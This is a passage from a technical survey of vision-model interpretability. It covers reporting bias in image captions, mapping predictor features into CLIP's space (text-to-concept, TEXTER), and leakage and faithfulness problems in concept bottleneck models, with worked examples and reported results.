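"Yellow" scores low here because nearly all the bananas are yellow, not because people mention the colour only 2 percent of the time. If they mentioned it ten times as often, p(t|z) and p(t) would both grow tenfold and the score would stay at 0.05. People's captioning habits start to matter when the data contains other things. If we add 1,000 photos of scooters, 50 of them yellow, and people mention that colour in 60 percent of captions for the yellow ones, "yellow" appears in 49 of the 2,000 captions. It then scores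 log(0.60 / 0.0245) ≈ 3.2 on a yellow scooter and log(0.02 / 0.0245) ≈ −0.2 on a yellow banana. The predictor detects the same yellow in both, but the word is now slightly less likely in a caption for a yellow banana than in one for a photo picked at random. If people mentioned yellow equally often for bananas and scooters, both would score about 0.7.

Comparing contrasting descriptions of the same picture helps. Nobody in the example calls a yellow banana green, so the model gives "green" an extremely low score and correctly chooses "a yellow banana" over "a green banana". Real models also handle colour better than the example suggests. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, point out that black shoes and a black horse are similar in colour, so a model can learn "black" from one and apply it to the other.

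The unknown constant also limits how we can interpret a single score. Adding the same amount to every entry in the similarity table changes neither the probabilities nor the loss, so matching pairs don't need a cosine similarity near 1. In practice, image and text embeddings tend to occupy separate regions of the shared space, and a correct caption may have a similarity of only 0.3. That doesn't mean the model assigns the caption a 30 percent probability of being correct. Similarly, two pictures may have a higher similarity than a picture and its caption without being a better match. It is safer to compare captions for one picture, or pictures for one caption.

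Trained models only approximate the ideal. The log ratio is minus infinity for a caption that could never belong to a picture, but a cosine similarity can't go below −1. *A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) cites this mismatch as a reason to doubt that such models learn the ratio at all. The formula is therefore a better guide to which way training pushes the scores than to their exact values.

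### What people leave out

The mention rates in the example were invented, but the habit is real, and researchers call it *reporting bias*. In *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015) give almost the same pair of cases, a yellow Vespa whose colour people mention and yellow bananas whose colour they don't. They measured the bias on COCO, a collection of everyday photos with five commissioned captions each and objects labelled separately by annotators. The most neglected kind of object appeared in the captions only about half as often as in the photos.

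A classifier that learns from captions learns this habit along with the objects. Misra and colleagues tried to separate the two by splitting the prediction for each word into a part for whether the thing is present and a part for whether people would mention it:

p(mentioned|x) = Σ p(mentioned|present = j, x) · p(present = j|x), summed over j = 0 and 1

Training compared only the left-hand side with the captions. The model could therefore give bananas a high probability of being yellow and a low probability of being called yellow, and still predict the captions correctly.

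They tested this on 73 kinds of object, using the separate labels as the truth. The score was mean average precision, which is 100 when, for each object, every picture containing it ranks above every picture without it. An ordinary classifier trained on the captions scored 63.7, the "present" part of the new model 66.8, and a classifier trained on the true labels 76.3. The new model therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between training on captions and training on true labels. But its prediction of what people would *mention* scored 66.5 on the same test, so using the "present" part instead of the "mentioned" part added only 0.3 points. Misra and colleagues attribute this small difference to people seldom leaving out these objects when they are large. The captions also don't guarantee a correct split, because a model could put people's whole habit of leaving things out into the "present"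 part and predict the captions equally well. Even a perfect split would give what is present in the picture, which may differ from what a predictor's latent state represents.

Kamath and colleagues tested whether a large enough dataset contains enough rare mentions for a model to learn from, looking at four things that people tend to omit. They counted how often captions in LAION, a collection of billions of web images with text, express each of the four. They then tested five sizes of OpenCLIP, a public version of CLIP trained on that collection.

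| | Share of LAION captions | Accuracy of OpenCLIP models | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact counts | 1.7% | 43–64% | 11% |
| Spatial relations ("left of") | 0.1% | 26–31% | 25% |
| Before or after an event | 0.2% | 52–59% | 50% |
| Negation ("not red") | 0.1% | 12–13% | 25% |

For comparison, the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2 percent of the captions. The models score below chance on negation because they tend to ignore "not", and the test's wrong answers negate something that is true of the picture. The counting score may overstate their ability, since those test images came from LAION.

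Kamath and colleagues compared 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on 80 million to 2 billion pairs. More training didn't improve accuracy on spatial or before-and-after relations. It helped very slightly with negation and somewhat more with counting. They extrapolated that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computation. This fits the formula, since more data improves the estimate of what describers write without changing what they write. Adding translated captions from other languages didn't help overall. It made counting much worse (23.3 percent, against 43.4 for the same design without them) and improved only negation, by four points.

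Other explanations are possible. Some researchers blame the training task, because a random batch will rarely contain both "a mug left of a plate" and "a mug right of a plate", so a model can pick the right caption without learning the difference. Kamath and colleagues regard their explanation as complementary to this one. OpenCLIP's image encoder also learned from the same captions, so we can't tell from these tests whether the information is missing from the image encoder or just isn't connected to words. The result applies to models trained on ordinary web captions. Some chat models from 2024, whose training data is undisclosed, did far better. OpenAI's o1 scored 97.6 percent on spatial relations, though only 64.7 percent on negation.

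Asking people for the missing information did work. Kamath and colleagues had annotators caption the same 100 COCO photos under COCO's original instructions and under instructions that asked for negations, before-or-after relations, counts and spatial relations. The new instructions raised the share of captions with a real negation from 2 to 52 percent, a before-or-after relation from 2 to 44 percent, a count from 23 to 39 percent, and a spatial relation from 8 to 14 percent. To test whether that many counts would be enough to help, they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, on existing data in which 39 percent of examples involved counting. Its counting accuracy rose from 49.8 to 54.4 percent, compared with 50.7 percent after the same amount of ordinary data. The gain is modest, but it came from about 26,000 examples.

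Language models that write captions in place of people need instructions too. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training text and was asked to include counts and positions, but many of the spatial phrases it added were wrong, such as "left of" for something on the right. Longer captions contained more of what people already tended to mention, and the rest stayed rare. So whoever collects the descriptions has to know in advance what is missing, and the writers have to be able to see it. Radiologists who can barely guess a patient's race from an X-ray could not include it in a caption, however clear the instructions.

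## Mapping the predictor's features into an existing image-text space

Contrastive alignment needs many captions because it trains text embeddings to match each new predictor's features. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) avoided this by reusing CLIP's text encoder. If a simple function can map a predictor's features to CLIP's image embeddings, CLIP's text encoder also works for that predictor. Fitting the function requires images but no captions or labels.

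### Fitting the map

For an image x, let f(x) be the predictor's latent state and u(x) the embedding from CLIP's image encoder. Text-to-concept looks for a matrix W and a vector b that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖W f(xᵢ) + b − u(xᵢ)‖²

The mapping is fitted by ordinary linear regression, with one regression for each number in CLIP's embedding. Both encoders stay frozen. Moayeri and colleagues used the ImageNet training images and found a random fifth of them was roughly enough.

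To score a word, a program inserts it into several templates, such as "a bad photo of the {}", and averages CLIP's embeddings of the resulting phrases into one vector v. The score for a picture is the cosine similarity between v and the picture's mapped features, W f(x) + b. Adding another word takes one pass through the text encoder and no further training.

The map is *affine*, so it can only take weighted sums of the features and add constants. A more flexible function might do some of the recognising itself, so its output would reveal less about the predictor. The map's accuracy depends on what it is fitted to do. When Moayeri and colleagues fitted it to sort labelled ImageNet pictures by class name, rather than to reproduce CLIP's embeddings, accuracy rose by about 5 percent on tasks related to ImageNet and fell by about 11 percent on unrelated ones.

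The method also works in reverse, turning a vector into a word. The map takes any vector from the predictor's space to CLIP's space, where an existing program, ZeroCap, steers the language model GPT-2 towards words that fit the vector. Moayeri and colleagues applied this to the final layers of three ImageNet classifiers. Each layer has one vector per class, and the classifier picks the class whose vector best matches the picture's features. The researchers rescaled each vector to the usual size of picture features, mapped it, and had GPT-2 complete "Image of a" with one word.

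### Results from 2023

The predictors in these experiments had about 25 million parameters each and were trained only on ImageNet. The self-supervised vision transformers sorted ImageNet pictures into 17 coarse categories with about 85 percent accuracy, although their training had included no category names. DINOv2 with its own text encoder has since done nearly as well on ImageNet's 1,000 finer categories, but that encoder had to learn from captions, whereas text-to-concept needed only a linear layer.

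Most of the predictors did barely better than guessing at reading digits. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that they may not have learned what distinguishes one digit from another, since this is of little use on ImageNet. The map could also be the cause, because it was fitted on the same pictures, and preserving information about digits would have done equally little to improve the fit. A linear probe trained on labelled digits would tell the two explanations apart.

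Most predictors named colours better than CLIP's own image encoder did. This is weak evidence, because the test used only 11 plain patches, one per colour, so a single patch moves the score by nine points. Of the 28 attributes that Moayeri and colleagues checked on photographs, colours were the least reliable and parts of objects the most.

For the reverse direction, they showed people a decoded word beside a collage of pictures from the class:

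| Classifier | Word is relevant to the pictures | Word describes the main object or a similar one | Word describes the main object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.1% | 88.4% | 71.4% |
| Swin | 94.5% | 84.6% | 69.5% |
| DINO | 92.2% | 76.5% | 60.5% |

"Relevant" is a loose standard, since it includes words for anything else common in the pictures. The DINO classifier's vector for "water tower" came out as "freeway". Moayeri and colleagues consider such cases useful because they may reveal that a classifier relies on an object's surroundings. ResNet-50's vector for "rapeseed" came out as "yellow". Perhaps that classifier relies on the color yellow, or perhaps its vector means only "rapeseed" and the association with yellow comes from CLIP.

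### What the map learns

To see how CLIP could add the yellow, consider the best possible map. For any given latent state z, the vector with the smallest average squared distance to a set of embeddings is their mean. So the ideal map is

h(z) = E[u(x) | f(x) = z]

or the average CLIP embedding of all the images that put the predictor in state z. Taking the dot product with a word's vector v gives

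v · h(z) = E[v · u(x) | f(x) = z]

If we ignore the division by the vectors' lengths, a word's score is therefore the average score CLIP would give it over all images for which the predictor produces the same features. This average is the target of the fit, though an affine map only approximates it. The average has the same form as p(t|z), the distribution learned by an interface that trains on descriptions, with CLIP in place of the describer.

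The map therefore cannot express anything that CLIP's embeddings leave out. *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (2026) plotted CLIP's embeddings of 300 video frames of students in two dimensions. The embeddings grouped by face, lighting and background instead of by how engaged the student was. A two-dimensional plot can hide a weak signal, but the correct text description also did not score highest for any of the four levels of engagement. Even if a predictor recognised engagement perfectly, mapping it into this space would give nearly the same averages for engaged and bored students, so the interface could report almost nothing about engagement.

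The map can also add things. Imagine a predictor that recognises flamingos but does not register colour, and suppose that 99 of every 100 flamingos in the fitting pictures are pink and one is white. With invented CLIP scores:

| | Pink flamingo | White flamingo | Average for the colour-blind predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a pink bird" | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.299 |
| "a white bird" | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.201 |

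The predictor is in the same state for both birds, so both get the scores in the last column. The interface reports a pink bird, by a wide margin, even when the flamingo is white. It would nearly always be right on ordinary photographs, so anyone who checked it on those would wrongly conclude that the predictor detects pink.

Research on *model stitching*, which joins the first part of one network to the last part of another through a small trained layer, has produced real cases of this kind. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched a network trained on plain coloured squares into one trained on grey handwritten digits. The combined network was 100 percent accurate on the coloured squares, although they contain no digits. The stitching layer was trained with labels, so it could learn which colour should lead to which output.

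Text-to-concept uses no labels, but matching features directly can also mislead. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, used a fitted layer to feed one network's features into another. The first network relied on a coloured pixel planted in each picture to give away its class, while the second recognised the objects. Even when they fitted the layer only to match the second network's features, the two networks looked highly compatible at the deeper layers. They then generated a new image for each picture by adjusting random noise until the first network's features were almost the same as for the original. When they fitted the layer on these images, agreement fell to chance. The second network could still distinguish the new images from the originals.

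### A test with a white flamingo

The same idea works with pictures that a person can understand. A researcher can recolour only the bird in photographs of flamingos, so that each photograph has a pink and a white version, and then compare the scores for "a pink flamingo" and "a white flamingo" on both. If the interface reports the colour in the predictor's features, the higher-scoring caption should change between versions. It should stay the same if the interface infers the colour from the kind of bird.

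Networks that register little colour are easy to find. Many self-supervised methods randomly shift the colours of training pictures and require the features to stay the same. *Planckian Jitter* (2022) calls the effect on the features "color crippling", and *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) found that stronger shifts left less colour information in the features. To make a predictor fully colour-blind, one can convert every picture to grey before the predictor receives it, while still giving CLIP the colour version during fitting.

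White is an awkward choice, however, because CLIP itself handles it badly. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) gave CLIP simple shapes on plain backgrounds and asked for the shape's colour. When the shape was white, grey or black and the background was coloured, CLIP chose the right colour 0.15 percent of the time and almost always chose the background's. The test might fail on a white flamingo in blue water for this reason alone, so it should also include a blue or green flamingo and be run first on CLIP's own image embeddings.

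CLIP has other biases that could distort the result. *When are Lemons Purple?* (2022) examined 100 of CLIP's mistakes on questions about colour and attributed about half to associations between concepts. In a photograph with a banana and some black-and-white portraits, CLIP gave the banana's colour as black. The photographs should also contain no lettering. When *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) presented the made-up word "zarp" in coloured ink, CLIP chose "zarp" over the name of the colour every time.

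A third measurement, a linear probe for colour on the predictor's own features, helps locate a failure. For a flamingo recoloured blue, the main outcomes would be:

| CLIP's own embedding | Mapped features | Probe on the predictor | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Blue | Blue | The interface reports a colour that the predictor registers |
| Blue | Pink | Blue | The predictor registers the colour, but the map loses it |
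| Blue | Pink | No better than chance | The interface fills in the usual colour |
| Pink | Any | Any | CLIP cannot support this test |

The probe has to learn from things that come in many colours, such as cars and shirts, or it may learn an object's usual colour instead of the colour visible in the picture. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) trained probes to name an object's usual colour from grey pictures with the brightness evened out. With DINOv2 features, the probes were right 42 to 48 percent of the time on kinds of object absent from the training data, depending on the size of the network. Always guessing the most common colour would have been right 14 percent of the time.

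So "pink" for a grey flamingo might not come entirely from CLIP. The predictor's state may contain information about the usual colour of such animals. If it does, the word reflects that information, but it isn't evidence that the predictor detected pink in this picture.

One remedy is to refit the map on pictures in which half the flamingos are pink and half are white. With the invented scores above, the colour-blind predictor would then get 0.26 for "a pink bird" and 0.24 for "a white bird", whichever bird it was shown, so the gap would shrink from about 0.10 to 0.02. A predictor that registers colour could still get the right scores for each bird. A clearly higher score for "a pink bird" would then be good evidence about the flamingo in the picture. But people can only balance the associations they have thought of, and CLIP has learned many others from its captioned pictures.

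### Isolating what drives the decision

Even if a map passed the flamingo test, its descriptions would cover everything in the latent state, including parts that don't affect the output. This is why text-to-concept returned "cushions" for the cat picture, while TEXTER, the method of Yamauchi and colleagues, returned "whisker spots". TEXTER keeps the affine map but changes its input.

TEXTER first estimates how much each number in the classifier's features contributed to the predicted class. If F is the function that turns the features z into the class's score, the contribution of the j-th number, or *neuron*, is

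sⱼ = zⱼ · (1/M) Σₘ ∂F(mz/M)/∂zⱼ, summed over m = 1 to M, with M = 100

This raises the features from zero to their actual values in 100 steps, averages how strongly the class's score responds to neuron j over those steps, and multiplies that average by neuron j's value. When F is a weighted sum, the result is the neuron's weight times its value, which is what the neuron added to the score.

The program then takes the six neurons that contribute most and generates a *concept image* that makes them respond as strongly as possible, while keeping some of the statistics of natural pictures. It cuts six patches from this image, runs them through the classifier and the affine map, and compares the results with a list of candidate phrases. The three phrases with the highest average similarity become the explanation.

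For vision transformers this works only with an extra step. Yamauchi and colleagues checked how often the classifier assigns the concept image to the class it had predicted for the original picture. A standard vision transformer did so 11 percent of the time. They then added a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that represents the features with eight times as many units, only a tenth of them active at once. Selecting the six contributors from those units raised the figure to 99 percent. For a DINO ResNet-50, the same step lowered it from 79 to 48 percent.

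A high figure shows that the concept image contains enough to produce the same prediction, but not that the original picture contained the same evidence. For example, if a neuron responds most strongly to whisker spots but also responds to dotted fabric, the concept image would show whisker spots even if the neuron had responded to a dotted cushion under the cat in the original picture.

### How good the phrases are

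Yamauchi and colleagues compared TEXTER's phrases with text-to-concept's and with phrases drawn at random from the same list. TEXTER's phrases scored highest for all five classifiers on CLIP's measure of how well a text fits an image (for ResNet-50, 0.227 against 0.207 and 0.205). But the comparison used TEXTER's own concept images, and TEXTER had chosen its phrases for their similarity to those images. In a test on ImageNet that used the original photographs instead, text-to-concept's phrases scored highest for every classifier. Each method scored highest on the kind of image it was built to describe, and neither comparison establishes what the classifier used.

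A more independent test used a separate model to find the image region each phrase refers to. The researchers gradually deleted those regions and measured the class's score along the way, so a lower average score means the regions mattered more. For the DINO ResNet-50, the average was 0.288 with TEXTER's phrases and 0.338 with either text-to-concept's phrases or random ones. TEXTER also did best for the other four classifiers, and in the opposite test, which adds the regions to a blank image.

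This is decent evidence that TEXTER's phrases refer to the right regions of the image, but it doesn't show that the classifier used the property each phrase names. Yamauchi and colleagues note that "cat body" and "striped pattern" may cover much the same area. Similarly, TEXTER returned "pink plumage" for the spoonbill, a pink wading bird, and deleting the plumage removes its shape and texture along with the pink. The earlier steps don't show that the classifier used colour either. If it ignored colour, the features of its concept image would contain no colour information, but the affine map could still add "pink", as it does for a flamingo.

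The phrase list makes this more likely, because the language model that writes most of it is given the name of the class but not the picture. "Pink plumage" may be on the list only because the language model has learned that spoonbills are pink. Nearly every phrase on the list is a sensible description of the class, so even a poor choice will sound like a reason.

The measurements partly reflect this. The larger gains came from tests on pictures that could contain several kinds of object. These tests put the phrases for all the predicted classes in one list, so a method could gain just by choosing phrases for the right class. On ImageNet, where each list covered one class, TEXTER's lead over random phrases for ResNet-50 shrank from 0.022 to 0.007. Yamauchi and colleagues attribute the smaller differences to ImageNet pictures usually showing one large object, with less variety to describe.

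They also suggest that uniformly low similarities may mean that phrases are missing from the list. A stricter check would be to add false alternatives such as "blue plumage" and "grey plumage" and run TEXTER on a spoonbill recoloured blue. If "pink plumage" still ranked first even though CLIP itself recognised the bird as blue, the phrase would not describe what the classifier had detected.

Another approach removes a concept and checks whether the prediction changes. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) fit one affine map from a classifier's features to CLIP's space and another back. They first subtract the average from CLIP's image and text embeddings, because the two kinds occupy separate regions. In one version of the method, they then change a picture's vector just enough to bring its score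 for a chosen word to zero while keeping its scores for the other words in a fixed vocabulary. They map the result back and pass it to the classifier.

For one picture of a ship, keeping "harbour" and erasing every other concept was enough to preserve the prediction. Erasing concepts directly tests whether the classifier uses them, which neither text-to-concept nor TEXTER's similarity scores can do. But a single picture may have hundreds or thousands of sets of concepts that are each enough to preserve the prediction, so the method rarely gives one reason. It also inherits CLIP's associations. A classifier that doesn't register colour may still recognise flamingos partly by the direction that the map labels "pink". Unless "flamingo" was also in the vocabulary and kept its score, erasing "pink" could then change the prediction and make the classifier appear to rely on colour.

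## Routing predictions through named concepts

Erasing a concept from a trained classifier is difficult because its training didn't keep "pink" separate from "flamingo". A concept bottleneck addresses this in its architecture, which computes the prediction from the concept scores alone.

### From picture to concepts to prediction

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that grades arthritis in knee X-rays. A network g turns the X-ray x into ten scores for things radiologists look for, such as bone spurs or a narrow gap between the bones. A smaller network f turns the ten scores into a grade. The prediction is f(g(x)), so the X-ray can affect the grade only through those ten scores. Another model in the paper identifies 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

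Each training example has an input x, concept labels c and a correct answer y. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

- *Independent* training fits g to predict c from x, and separately fits f to predict y from the true c. Only at test time does f receive g's scores.
- *Sequential* training fits g first and then fits f on g's scores.
- *Joint* training fits both at once by minimising L(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L(gⱼ(x), cⱼ), where L measures error and λ sets how much the concepts count.

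| | Error in arthritis grade (scale 0–3) | Wrong species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% (linear probe) |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on X-rays, but it reduced it somewhat on birds. Joint training, which can adjust the concept scores to help predict the species, recovered more than half of the lost accuracy.

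The main attraction is that a user can *intervene* by replacing a concept's score with another value and seeing what happens to the prediction. Correcting two concepts lowered the error in the arthritis grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Interventions also show whether the score affects the output, which a probe can't. Anyone can check a claim such as "Without the high score for a narrow joint, the grade would not have been severe," though Koh and colleagues point out that this claim is about the model rather than about knees.

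Routing predictions through named concepts only works if each score measures the concept it is named after. In a joint model with λ at 0.01, replacing the concept scores with their true values made the predicted grades slightly less accurate.

Individual annotations of the birds were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". The score for "black wings" is therefore trained to indicate whether the bird belongs to a species that usually has them, even when the wings are out of sight.

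### Which model the scores describe

A bottleneck built this way is a new model. Koh and colleagues started from networks trained on everyday photographs and changed their weights using the concept labels. The scores may describe the resulting model well, but we can learn little from them about the original network. Doing this to V-JEPA would replace a model trained on video alone with one also trained on people's categories.

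A *post-hoc* bottleneck leaves the predictor frozen. A small layer π converts the predictor's latent state z into concept scores, and a new final layer h computes the prediction h(π(z)). The scores are readings of the original latent state, much like the outputs of linear probes, but the prediction comes from a new model. If the original was a classifier with its own final layer, h may compute the same answers in a different way, and an intervention on the scores tests only what h uses. V-JEPA doesn't classify anything, so the bottleneck would explain a classification made by h rather than by the predictor.

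The layer π needs concept labels, which can come from a separate collection of annotated pictures or from CLIP. In the *label-free* version described in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026), a language model writes a list of concepts, and π learns to reproduce CLIP's similarity between each picture and each concept. CLIP then supplies the descriptions, so its associations affect the scores.

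*Language in a Bottle* (2022) takes its scores directly from CLIP, so it reports on CLIP rather than on a text-free predictor. Its highest-weighted concepts include "great tool for pounding object" for "hammer" and "heaviest living species of bovid" for "water buffalo". A photograph can't show that an animal belongs to the heaviest species of its kind. CLIP can presumably match that phrase to the picture only by recognising the buffalo, which would make the explanation circular.

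Other designs find the concepts in the model before naming them. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) trains a sparse autoencoder on the features of CLIP's image encoder and labels its units with words from the 20,000 most frequent in English. This makes the list of concepts less likely to omit something important to the encoder, although the names still depend on CLIP's text encoder. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) has a multimodal language model name each concept from the pictures that score highest on it. It then has a language model rate the concepts, with instructions to rate shortcuts such as background descriptions low, and drops those with low ratings. This filter may improve the classifier, but it is bad for an audit, because an auditor would want to find out if the model relies on the background.

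### Zebras, tigers and the second decimal

Suppose a model scores zebras at 0.97 and tigers at 0.91 on "striped". Both scores are correct, because both animals have stripes. But a later layer can compute 100 × (score − 0.94), which gives 3 for a zebra and −3 for a tiger. These values convert to probabilities of about 95 and 5 percent that the animal is a zebra, so the model can tell the animals apart using a concept they share. This is called *leakage*, which means that a concept score carries information the concept's name doesn't cover. Rounding both scores to 1 removes the difference, so the later layer can no longer tell the animals apart from this score.

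*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gives a more extreme case. The task is to say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and the only concepts are "4" and "5", but none of the pictures show a 4 or a 5. The correct value of both concepts is therefore always "absent", which gives no information about the answer. The model's unrounded concept scores still contain information about whether the digit is odd or even, presumably because some digits look more like a 4 or a 5 than others.

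Leaked information is sometimes more closely related to the concept. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes a model that separated red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers by its confidence that the breast had a solid pattern. The confidence was below 70 percent for red-bellied woodpeckers and higher for the vast majority of red-headed ones. This is probably because, in the photographs, the red-headed bird's breast is pure white, while the red-bellied bird's often has orange dots. Both breasts are labeled solid, but lower confidence is reasonable for the red-bellied bird. Rounding the scores removes this difference along with the rest of the leaked information.

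Joint training encourages leakage because it rewards any change to the scores that helps the final prediction. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) tested this by giving models only one concept at a time. The joint model predicted the target better than a model given the concept's true value. Independent and sequential models did about as well as the model given the true value.

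Rounding is the simplest remedy, and it can work with little loss of accuracy. In Park's main comparison, it lowered accuracy from 67.5 to 67.3 percent on birds and from 39.3 to 38.0 percent on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object. Rounding isn't a complete remedy, because if training puts little weight on the concepts, a model can give a concept the wrong value for one class and the right value for another, and a wrong 0 distinguishes the classes as well as a decimal does.

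*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the designer specify which concepts may influence which classes. If "striped" has no connection to "zebra", the decimals in its score can't help identify a zebra. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) adds an estimate of the leakage to the training loss. It also tries to improve concept detection, because the researchers found that poorly detected concepts leaked more than well-detected ones.

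### Measuring it

Kalampalikis and colleagues define leakage as

Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best accuracy possible from the true concepts, 0)

A model might have to tell 100 zebras from 100 tigers using only the concept "striped". The concept's true value is 1 for all 200 animals, so a classifier given the true values can be at most 50 percent accurate. If a model uses the decimals in its predicted concept values to classify 95 percent correctly, Λ is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. Rounding the predicted values removes those decimals and reduces Λ to 0.

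If the true concepts fully determine the class, as the bird attributes nearly do, the best possible accuracy is 100 percent and Λ is 0 however much the scores leak. One way to detect leakage in such cases is to test concepts that shouldn't help predict the class. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) sorts the concepts by how closely their true values correlate with the class, starting with the least relevant. It then trains one classifier on the predicted values of the first few concepts and another on their true values, and repeats this with longer lists. Wherever the predicted values work better, they contain information about the class that the true values don't.

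Another measure examines each concept separately. With I for mutual information (how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another) and H(y) for the total uncertainty about the class, the *concept-task leakage* of concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(predicted cᵢ; y) − I(true cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

For the zebras and tigers, the true value of "striped" gives no information about the class, but the predicted score identifies it completely, so CTL is 1. *CBM-Bench* (2026) reports the average over all concepts, which can hide a single concept that leaks heavily. If one of 112 bird attributes fully revealed the species and the rest leaked nothing, the average would be 0.009.

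A model can also get a low value by not using its concepts to predict the class. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports 0.052 for a standard bottleneck and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM predicts the class from the image instead, so its concept scores, though clean, don't explain the prediction.

### Shuffled labels and true values

Park ran two tests that don't require estimating information. The first gives each training picture the concept labels of another random picture and retrains the model. The labels still appear in their usual combinations but no longer describe the pictures they are attached to. If predictions depend on what the concepts mean, accuracy should fall to chance, which is 1 percent on CIFAR-100. Accuracy did fall to 1 percent for a bottleneck with rounded scores. A label-free bottleneck built on frozen CLIP features reached 65.3 percent with shuffled labels and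 64.8 percent with the correct ones.

To get this result, Park had to switch off a step of the label-free method that discards poorly learned concepts, because it would have discarded all of them. That step guards against meaningless concepts, which can't be detected from the method's class accuracy.

The other test inserts true values for some concepts, in random order:

| | No true values | 10 true values | 50 true values |
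|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rounded scores | 86.8% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, label-free | 86.7% | 85.1% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR-100, rounded scores | 62.0% | 62.6% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100, label-free | 64.8% | 64.0% | 61.2% |

Inserting true concept values improves predictions when the scores are rounded, as expected, but worsens them in the label-free model. This fits the idea that each inserted value overwrites information the final layer was using, though leakage may not be the whole explanation. The label-free scores are continuous, so a true value has to be inserted as some typical score, and the resulting combinations of scores may never have appeared in the final layer's training. The "true" values for these datasets also come from CLIP, so the test measures agreement with CLIP's labels rather than with what is in the picture.

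### RIVAL10, and scores without names

The text-to-concept map can also supply the scores for a bottleneck. Moayeri and colleagues tested this on RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet pictures in ten classes with labels for 28 attributes. They used the map to compare a ResNet-50's features for each picture with the 28 attribute names, then trained a linear layer to predict the class from the 28 similarities. The linear layer was correct 93.8 percent of the time, compared with 94.5 percent for a linear classifier trained on the true attributes.

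The scores were much less impressive, with an average AUC of 0.8. In about one comparison out of five, a picture without the attribute scored higher than a picture with it. It seems odd that such rough scores predict the class almost as well as the true attributes do.

Many rough attribute scores can add up to a good prediction without any leakage. Suppose the scores for each attribute follow two bell curves of equal width, one for pictures with the attribute and one for pictures without it. An AUC of 0.8 means the curves are about 1.19 standard deviations apart, so a single score separates two classes that differ in that attribute with 72 percent accuracy. If two classes differ in ten attributes and the errors are independent, the combined separation is 1.19 × √10, or about 3.8, and the accuracy rises to 97 percent.

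But the errors probably aren't independent. All 28 scores come from the same features, and the ResNet-50 had learned to tell ImageNet classes apart before anyone named an attribute. The linear layer may be recovering the class from those features. Neither Λ nor the 94.5 percent figure shows whether it is, because Λ is 0 when 93.8 is below 94.5, and the 94.5 percent comes from a separate classifier. Feeding the true attributes into the layer trained on the similarities would be more informative.

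The bottleneck classified one picture of a truck as a ship, and the concept that contributed most to "ship" was "blue". Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the model associates ships with blue water and sky. The "blue" score did push the prediction towards "ship", since the prediction is a weighted sum of the concept scores. It is less certain that this score measures blueness, because the colour scores were the least reliable. The mistake also comes from the new linear layer, so it doesn't show that the ResNet-50 itself confuses blue things with ships.

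In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept layer with random numbers, so that each "concept" was a meaningless random direction in the latent state. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of directions and approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Bottlenecks with real concept names, taken from an annotated dataset, a database of general knowledge or a language model, were only marginally more accurate than those with the same number of random directions.

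The reason is simple in the linear case. A latent state has many numbers, but suppose the states vary in only m independent ways, so that z = Uv for some fixed matrix U and a list v of m numbers. If P is a random matrix with at least m rows, the scores are s = Pz = PUv. Such a matrix almost never loses information about v, so the final layer can solve for it and recover the whole latent state:

z = U(PU)⁺s

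where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a version of the inverse for matrices that aren't square. The final layer can then apply the original classifier's own weights to z. So it can predict as well as the original while its "concepts" are nonsense.

Schmalwasser and colleagues drew random directions rather than random words. But when CLIP's text encoder supplies the concepts, each word is also a fixed direction, so a long enough list of random words should work for the same reason. RIVAL10 has only ten classes, so 28 arbitrary words might classify its images fairly accurately. The accuracy with those words would be the right baseline for the 93.8 percent.

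### Was there ever a bottleneck?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that leakage is a flaw in the design itself. Training requires each score to contain all the information about its concept but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. In the worst case, one score could encode the whole picture, for example with the first decimal indicating whether the animal is striped and the remaining digits encoding the pixels.

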